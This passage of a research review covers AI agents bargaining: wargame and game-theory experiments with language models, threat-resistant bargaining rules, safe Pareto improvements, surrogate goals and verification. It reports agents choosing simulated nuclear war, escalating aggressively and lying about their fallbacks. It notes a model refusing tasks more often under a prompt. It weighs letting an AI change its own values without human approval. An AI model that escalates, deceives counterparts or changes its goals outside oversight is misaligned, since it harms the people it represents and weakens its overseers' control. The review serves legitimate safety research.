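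The instructions may also have encouraged aggression by describing one leader as unpredictable and, in some cases, telling the player that its opportunity might not come again. The players repeated such phrases when they explained their choices, so behaviour that looks like a language model's character may partly be the role it was playing. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and their behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers described the crisis.

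Full simulated nuclear war occurred three times, always under a deadline. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing actions scored at 725 and 950. Brinkmanship carries the same danger of accidental escalation.

### Deadlines and messages in simpler games

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced the crisis to a single choice of whether to attack. Two agents make this choice in each period, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The outcomes for each agent, from best to worst, are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and holding back while the other attacks. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games in each of four conditions.

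When the agents didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games did, including those played by Sonnet, which never went to war when the end was unknown. The agents often worked backwards from the end. In the last period there is no future peace to protect, so both should attack. If both will attack then, there is no peace to protect in the ninth period either, and so on back to the first. Three quarters of the wars in the ten-period games began in the first period. In Payne's simulation, by contrast, half of the deadline games went on almost until the deadline.

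Adding a third agent raised the war rate to 81%. Part of that increase is expected, because each extra agent might attack. The language models other than Sonnet went to war in 87% of games with two agents and 98% with three, but the rate would have risen to about 95% if the third agent had attacked as often as the first two, independently of them. The third agent made a real difference for Sonnet, whose war rate rose from zero to 30%.

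Allowing the agents to send public messages lowered the war rate from 65% to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling and reciprocity, but nearly all of the drop came before any agent had read a message. The agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and almost all the wars began in the first (51 of 52 without messages and 33 of 34 with them). The agents may have started fewer wars because they expected to be able to talk, or because the instructions mentioned communication.

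*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) gives a better test of whether reading messages helps. Four small language models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) played four kinds of game for ten rounds at a time, exchanging short, non-binding messages before each choice. One game was Snowdrift, also called Chicken, in which each player does better if the other gives way, but both do worst if neither does.

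Messages made the agents much steadier. An agent changed its choice from one round to the next 19% of the time with messages, compared with 64% without them. Mutual cooperation also rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Messages made behaviour significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of language model, game and story, and less steady in five.

Without messages, about 86% of the Qwen pairs in Snowdrift alternated throughout the game between both giving way and both standing firm, so they reached the worst outcome every second round. If each of those five clashes carried a 2% risk of disaster, the total risk over the ten rounds would be almost 10%, even though neither agent had tried to frighten the other. Messages raised average payoffs in all four games, but Lorè and colleagues had their agents choose between two fixed actions, not negotiate a division. The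 results therefore don't show whether messages would prevent a stalemate between agents that make their own demands.

### How well does theory predict these agents?

Theory correctly predicts that agents will misstate private facts when this might get them a better deal. It is less reliable at predicting who gains and whether agents will exaggerate their threats. The informed grocery traders did not have the advantage that theory predicts, and Payne's Claude player often understated its threats when simple bargaining theory predicts that it would exaggerate them.

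Private information also wasn't the main source of stalemate in these experiments. Agents that hid their limits almost always agreed on a price for groceries, while aggressive agents dividing the road failed to agree more than two thirds of the time, even though their fallbacks were public. This suggests that the demand game, which has many possible splits and no obvious way to choose one, describes some of today's agents better than a theory in which they calculate the best response to an unknown fallback. It doesn't show that secrecy is harmless, because the two experiments used different language models and rules.

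Some important predictions remain untested. These agents could not bind themselves to a demand or read each other's programs, so the experiments could not test whether agents race to commit first. Outside Payne's simulation, hardly any agent threatened to destroy anything. None of the experiments measured real high-stakes bargaining, since the groceries were imaginary, the states were fictional, and no owner stood to lose anything if the talks failed.

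The results also depend on which language models the researchers tested, and developers have since released newer ones. More capable agents might make better use of information about the other side, and so gain more from the lies that today's agents tell, but they might also be better at finding a compromise. Gemma agents almost always reached agreement under some instructions and did so less than a third of the time under others, so a test of the language model alone can't predict how often an agent built on it will reach a stalemate.

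## Which rules and commitments reduce the danger?

An owner who can't predict how an agent will bargain may still be able to change the rules so that agents gain less from threats and exaggeration. The owner can also commit the agent in advance to steps that make a failed negotiation less harmful, or ask someone both sides trust to check each side's claims.

### Rules that give the disagreement point less weight

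The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is an alternative to the Nash bargaining solution for getting from a disagreement point to a deal. It gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is what it would gain if the other agent received only its disagreement payoff.

Suppose the efficient deals lie on the curve u2 = 1 − u1² and both disagreement payoffs are zero. Nash's rule maximises u1(1 − u1²), which gives agent 1 a payoff of 0.577. Each agent could gain at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them equal payoffs of 0.618.

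If agent 1's fallback rises to 0.2, Nash's rule maximises (u1 − 0.2)(1 − u1²), and agent 1 gets 0.648. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, agent 1's largest possible gain falls to 0.8 because it starts higher, while agent 2's falls only to 0.96. Each agent receives about 58% of its largest possible gain, so agent 1 gets 0.665. The better fallback therefore raises agent 1's payoff by 0.071 under Nash's rule and by 0.047 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

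Two other rules mark the extremes. An equal-gains rule gives both agents the same gain over their disagreement payoffs. An equal-sacrifice rule makes both give up the same amount from the most they could get.

| Rule | Agent 1's payoff, fallback 0 | Agent 1's payoff, fallback 0.2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 0.618 | 0.704 | 0.086 |
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.648 | 0.071 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.665 | 0.047 |
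| Equal sacrifice | 0.618 | 0.636 | 0.018 |

If agent 1 had to spend 0.06 to improve its fallback this much, it would do so under the first two rules in the table but not under the other two. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) studied this effect in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*. In their model, agents can spend resources on arms before they bargain, which improves their own fallback but leaves less to share. When the agents are alike, their spending cancels out and is wasted. Both do best under the equal-sacrifice rule, because fallbacks affect the outcome least under that rule and so the agents have the least reason to arm. They conclude that norms against threats can have real benefits, even if those norms look like mere rhetoric.

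However, these rules all give the same result when the agents divide a pie. All four then split the surplus equally. In the running example, they give the agents 0.55 and 0.45, and an agent that overstates its fallback by 0.2 still gains 0.1. Armstrong's proof that some lie always benefits the liar also covers Kalai–Smorodinsky, which is symmetric and efficient.

### Ignoring threats that an agent wouldn't want to carry out

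A more radical approach changes which disagreement point the rule uses. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, starts *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* from the coco ("cooperative-competitive") value, which gives the same result as Nash's threat game for two agents who can pay each other. Diffractor objects that the coco value rewards agents for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. If one agent finds an action that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first agent can demand $500 for not taking it.

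Suppose a factory lies upstream of a fishery. The factory can choose among three actions, and the fishery can only offer it money.

| Factory's action | Fishery's payoff | Factory's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run as usual | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Run cleanly | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Dump waste | −20 | 5 | −15 |

Under the coco value, the factory threatens the action that maximises its own payoff minus the fishery's. Dumping gives the largest difference, 25, so the factory gets (14 + 25)/2 = 19.5 and the fishery gets −5.5. If dumping were impossible, the factory would threaten to run as usual and would get only 10. Being able to dump therefore gains the factory 9.5, even though it would never choose to dump for its own sake.

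The coco value, like Nash's solution to the threat game, relies on the axiom that an agent never loses by having more actions available. Diffractor rejects this axiom. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so a sensible opponent will swerve. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could reasonably demand that the driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, a target might pay an agent that can't help causing harm, but that doesn't mean it should pay an agent that has chosen to cause harm.

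Diffractor therefore proposes a disagreement point where each agent's action is its best response to the other's, even with no prospect of winning concessions. The factory's fallback is then to run as usual, and an equal split of the surplus gives it 10 and the fishery 4. In the earlier example where both agents could attack, each would do better to leave quietly once talks had failed, so the split returns from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45. Such a fallback is also more believable, because an agent that has to use it won't regret its choice.

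Diffractor concedes two problems. Many games have several disagreement points of this kind, and the agents may disagree about which to use. With more than two agents, it is also unclear what a coalition could get by itself, since that depends on whether the others cooperate or fight among themselves. A reply to the post adds that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. In the example, if the factory came to value dumping at 6.01 instead of 5, dumping would become its genuine fallback, and its payoff from the deal would rise from 10 to about 20.

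Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), which removes this jump. One agent, chosen at random, moves first. It picks an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that is best for the two of them together. For any action agent 1 picks, it can extract the largest total the agents could then reach, minus the most agent 2 could get by looking after only itself. Let s1 be the largest amount agent 1 can extract in this way, let s2 be the same for agent 2, and let M be the largest possible total. Agent 1 then gets

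(M + s1 − s2)/2,

and agent 2 gets the rest. With the fishery as agent 1, M is 14, s1 is 14 − 6 = 8 and s2 is 6, so the fishery gets 8 and the factory gets 6. The option to dump doesn't affect the result. If dumping were worth 6.01 to the factory, its payoff would rise by only 0.01. But the factory also gains nothing by switching to the clean process, which may seem unfair.

The ROSE value resists threats that do the same damage whatever the target does, but a threat that depends on the target's choice can still raise the threatener's payoff. Suppose the fishery can now damage the factory's pipes without lowering its own payoff. If it threatens to do 10 units of damage in every case, the total and the factory's best payoff both fall by 10, so the amount the fishery can extract, s1, stays at 8. If it threatens to do the damage unless the factory runs cleanly, the factory's best payoff falls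 only to 4, and the total is still 14. The fishery can then extract 10, which raises its payoff from 8 to 9.

Diffractor acknowledges this weakness to conditional threats. The fishery's gain is limited, because threatening even more damage wouldn't help it further, but most threats in bargaining are conditional. They are also hard to distinguish from legitimate incentives, such as an offer to pay for a clean river. The ROSE value doesn't deal with false fallbacks either. When two agents divide a pie, it gives them the usual 0.55 and 0.45, but agent 1 can still get 0.65 by convincingly claiming a fallback of 0.4.

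### Refusing some of the time

An agent can also discourage excessive demands without any agreed rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described one way in a 2013 post about agents with different ideas of fairness. Suppose both agents' fallbacks are zero and agent 2 thinks an equal split is fair, but agent 1 demands 0.7. Agent 2 would invite such demands if it always accepted them, but if it always refused, it would lose every deal with an agent whose idea of fairness differed even slightly from its own. It can instead accept with a probability just under 5/7, or about 71%. Agent 1 then expects just under 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5, slightly less than it would have got by asking for half.

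For any demand x above 0.5, agent 2 accepts with a probability just under 0.5/x. A demand slightly above 0.5 therefore carries only a small risk of stalemate. The talks fail about 9% of the time if agent 1 demands 0.55, and about 44% if it demands 0.9.

The policy has a drawback when agents sincerely disagree. If agent 1 honestly believes that it deserves 0.7 and won't ask for less, the talks fail about 29% of the time, even though neither agent is trying to exploit the other. Agent 2 can expect only about 0.21, compared with 0.3 if it always accepted. Refusing is worth this loss only if it changes what others demand, so they have to know about the policy in advance or learn about it from experience.

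Agent 2 also needs to know agent 1's fallback. In the running example, agent 2 might consider 0.55 a fair share for agent 1. If it knows that agent 1's fallback is 0.2, it should accept a demand of 0.7 slightly less than 70% of the time. If it wrongly thinks the fallback is zero, it will accept about 79% of the time, and agent 1 will get 0.59 on average by overclaiming, which is more than 0.55.

When failure would be a disaster, much rarer refusals are enough. If agent 1 would get −9.3 from a failure, a 2% chance of refusal reduces the expected value of a 0.7 demand to 0.5. But agent 2 must then deliberately accept a small risk of catastrophe, which is close to brinkmanship.

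Another version of Yudkowsky's idea avoids that risk by having the agent offer deals that are worse for both sides instead of refusing at random. In the example, agent 2 could accept 0.3 on condition that agent 1 takes just under 0.5 and the rest, about a fifth of the pie, is thrown away. Agent 1 still gains nothing by overclaiming, and the agents always reach a deal. They need a way to throw value away that agent 1 can't secretly undo. Agent 2 must also judge fairness independently of what agent 1 says is fair, or agent 1 will gain by claiming to hold an extreme view.

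### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can also keep their demands but change what happens when those demands clash. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one agent better off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement in 2022. It is a change in how the agents bargain that makes none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents don't have to predict how the bargaining would go or agree on what is fair.

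Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2, so war is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B. If A demands 0.75 and B demands 0.5, the demands add up to more than the territory is worth, and they will fight. Before the talks, the states could instruct their negotiators to make the same demands but settle any clash by a lottery that gives A the whole territory with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so each side is 0.2 better off than in a war, without having lowered its demand.

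The states must still agree on the odds, however. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war and B thinks A's chance is 50%, A values war at 0.5 and B values it at 0.3. Both would accept any lottery that gives A a 50% to 70% chance of winning, but each prefers a different one. If A thinks its chance in a war is 90% and B thinks it is 30%, no lottery is acceptable to both. A simulated war of the kind Clifton suggested could settle the matter, but only if both states trust the simulator.

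### The Pareto meet minimum

The dispute over the odds shows that choosing a safe Pareto improvement can itself become a bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) argues that agents can solve part of this problem without coordinating. As in DiGiovanni's later model, the agents bargain through programs that can read each other.

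In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The owners get payoffs of 3 and 1 if both assistants choose the first time slot, 1 and 3 if both choose the second, and 1 each if both choose the third. If the assistants choose different slots, the owners don't meet and get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it believes the other's program will probably give way to an unconditional demand. If both do this, the meeting doesn't happen.

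The agents can avoid this with renegotiation programs. Such a program first checks whether the other program can also renegotiate, then works out what the two original programs would have done. If the result is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out that improvement. Otherwise it acts as the original program would have. Both assistants could propose taking the third slot whenever their original programs would clash, which would give each owner 1 instead of nothing.

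Each program can name a set of outcomes it would accept, so that agreement doesn't depend on identical proposals. Assistant 1 might accept any outcome that gives the other owner no more than 1, and assistant 2 might do the same. The best outcome in both sets gives each owner 1. Each owner would also get 1 by conceding completely, because the worst efficient outcome for either owner is the other's favourite slot. This pair of payoffs, the lowest that each agent gets in any efficient outcome, is called the Pareto meet minimum.

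DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, agents never expect to lose by being willing to renegotiate at least this far. If both are willing, each is sure to get at least its Pareto meet minimum payoff. An agent that offers the other no more than the other would have got by conceding completely gives it no new reason to hold out. Each agent must be able to adapt its set of acceptable outcomes to the other's program, because an agent that added a modest outcome whatever the opponent could miss a better deal with a more generous one.

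The guarantee limits how much the agents can lose, but it doesn't limit how often their demands are incompatible. In the running example, if the agents can divide the pie in any way, the worst efficient deal for each agent gives it nothing, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0). If the talks would otherwise end with both agents carrying out their attacks, for payoffs of −0.1 and −0.3, renegotiation raises both payoffs to at least zero. Their largest combined loss, compared with a deal, falls from 1.4 to 1. But an ordinary stalemate already gives them 0.2 and 0.1, so the guarantee does nothing to prevent it. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no stronger guarantee holds in general, because some agents have beliefs that make them unwilling to go beyond the minimum.

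Like DiGiovanni's later model, this one doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. But the assumptions it does make are strong:

- The agents know each other's payoffs, so there are no private fallbacks.
- They can read each other's source code exactly, and they choose their programs independently.
- They are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.
- When an agent expects to do equally well either way, it chooses to renegotiate.

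The assumption about punishment is the most doubtful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the London research group where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote the article, now says in its research agenda that the program used for the main result needs reworking. Because that program offers its minimum outcome unconditionally, an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively against it. The proposed fix is to make the offer only to opponents that don't do this, but the group hasn't yet confirmed that it works.

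### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal protects an agent's owner from threats by giving the agent something else to care about. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

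In the running example, agent 1 raised its share to 0.65 with a threat that would have left it with 0.1 and agent 2 with −0.2. If agent 2 has a surrogate goal, agent 1 can get the same 0.65 by threatening to destroy 0.1 of its own payoff. If the talks then fail, each agent gets 0.1, which is 0.3 better for agent 2's owner than if agent 1 had carried out the original threat. Agent 1 does equally well with either threat, so it has no reason to switch. Agent 2 could give it one by responding just as strongly to a surrogate threat that destroys slightly less than 0.1, or by giving in less often to the original kind.

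Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an expensive directory listing. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading them would cost. A third version contains a pointless threat that a sensible agent should ignore.

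The researchers compared four methods:

- Prompting: they explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: they trained the model further on examples, so that it responded to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- Three steps: one prompt asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, a separate prompt asked it to translate that threat into an ordinary one, and a third asked it to respond to the translation.
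- Three steps with a trained translator: they also fine-tuned the model that did the translation.

The three-step method keeps the prompts separate so that the model isn't told that the threat is a surrogate. If it were told, it might refuse more often, because the threat wouldn't really hurt anyone.

For each scenario, the researchers used 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in, and compared this with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat. Fine-tuning came closest to the desired behaviour, and the three-step method did almost as well. Simple prompting did much worse.

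Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning although nobody had made a threat. An agent that took its surrogate goal too literally might waste resources on this. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't. Simple prompting also lowered some scores on tests of general ability, especially for Claude 3 Opus, apparently because that model refused to answer more often. The three-step method had little or no effect on those scores, so the researchers favour it overall.

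The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with that model the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to translate threats. All the models are now old. In early trials, before the researchers changed anything, some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore had to write instructions that produced more varied and sensible behaviour.

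More importantly, the experiment tested only the target's side. No agent chose between an ordinary threat and a surrogate one, so the results don't show that real threateners would switch to surrogate threats. The target could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, the matching response to burned money would be unclear.

### Would agents adopt these commitments?

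A safeguard that would make everyone better off can still fail to be adopted because nobody wants to go first. An agent may fear that others will bargain harder once they know it has a safeguard, whether or not they adopt one too. It may also fear that the other side will insist on a different safeguard. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this certain enough to rely on.

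The most serious objection to such safeguards is that agents will demand more if they lose less from a stalemate, much as insurance can make people less careful. In the earlier example with uniform fallbacks, about 60% of negotiations failed when both agents expected to lose an extra 0.1 each in a stalemate. If a safeguard removes that loss and the agents adjust their claims accordingly, the failure rate rises to 72%.

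The agents still gain from the safeguard. Their combined gain over their original fallbacks, after subtracting the damage, rises from about 0.04 to 0.14 per negotiation. But people outside the negotiation may lose. If each stalemate harms them and the safeguard does nothing to protect them, the extra stalemates increase the total harm to them by about a fifth. To offset this, the safeguard would have to prevent at least 17% of the harm each stalemate does to them. A lottery that replaces a war easily prevents that much, but an arrangement that protects only the two negotiators may not.

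One response is to take part in a safeguard only with agents whose demands don't depend on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't joined the safeguard. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side joins meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% knowing beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

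Both conditions are hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Reading the agent's program may help if the program chooses the demands, but not if a human owner chose them after hearing about the safeguard. A surrogate goal might be easier to check, since the other side could inspect the change in the agent's goals and then see that the agent makes all later decisions itself.

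That solution depends on the agent adopting the surrogate goal before its demands are set. The agent then cares about the surrogate threats when it chooses its demands, so it has a reason to be careful. An owner who sets the demands beforehand lacks that reason, because the owner has nothing to lose from those threats. Developers could also rule out the safeguard by accident. For example, a strict ban on an AI system changing its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone. An exception for such cases might help, but it would weaken a rule meant to keep the system under control, and other parties would have to trust the system not to abuse it.

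A surrogate goal leaves the threatener's chance of success unchanged, so a target that could credibly commit to refusing all threats might do better by doing that instead. But if both sides adopt firm policies like this, the danger of a commitment race returns.

### Verification by a trusted third party

Safeguards against destructive threats do little to stop agents from making false claims about their fallback options. A trusted third party could check the evidence for these claims, such as a rival offer or the price of the same goods elsewhere. It could then tell both sides what it found, or only whether a deal is possible.

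The third party has to check the claims, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to a mediator that relies on the agents' own reports.

Agents might volunteer for such checks. If checking is free and reliable, an agent with an excellent fallback will want proof of it, because others would otherwise assume that its fallback is only average. Once the strongest agents have proof, an agent without it looks weaker, so those with fairly good fallbacks will want proof too. This continues until all but the weakest agents want proof. It can stop early if checks are expensive or disclosure is harmful. Japan couldn't have proved its strength in 1904 without giving away its plans, although a third party that kept the details secret might have solved that problem.

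The agents may not be willing to pay much for verification. In the uniform example, they lose only 0.026 of the pie per negotiation to missed agreements, so even perfect checks are worth no more than that to them. If stalemates also harm third parties, the checks may be worth far more to those parties, so they or their governments may have to pay for the checks or require them.

The checks would also have to be precise. Under the earlier bound, each agent's overstatement must stay below about a fortieth of the pie to keep missed agreements below 5% of negotiations in this example. Checks that precise may be possible for a market price, but probably not for a state's chance of winning a war.

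Occasional checks can work if the penalties are large enough. Suppose an agent that overstates its fallback by 0.2 gains 0.1 if nobody checks. If the third party catches it, the agent must use its true fallback and pay a fine. With a 50% chance of a check, a fine of 0.1 removes the incentive to lie. With a 10% chance, the fine must be 0.9, almost the entire pie. Such a fine would also ruin agents that made an honest mistake. The third party must be hard to bribe, since the liar could offer it part of the gain.

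Verifying claims about harm calls for more caution, because confirming that an agent's program would attack makes its threat more credible. A safer third party would confirm that an agent has rival offers or other peaceful alternatives, but refuse to certify that it is ready to do damage.

Agents can fail to reach a deal even when they know the fallbacks perfectly, as Zhou and colleagues' driving agents did. They could have benefited from help choosing a split, and a third party that has verified the fallbacks is well placed to propose one. The agents would have to accept the proposal before either committed to a higher demand.
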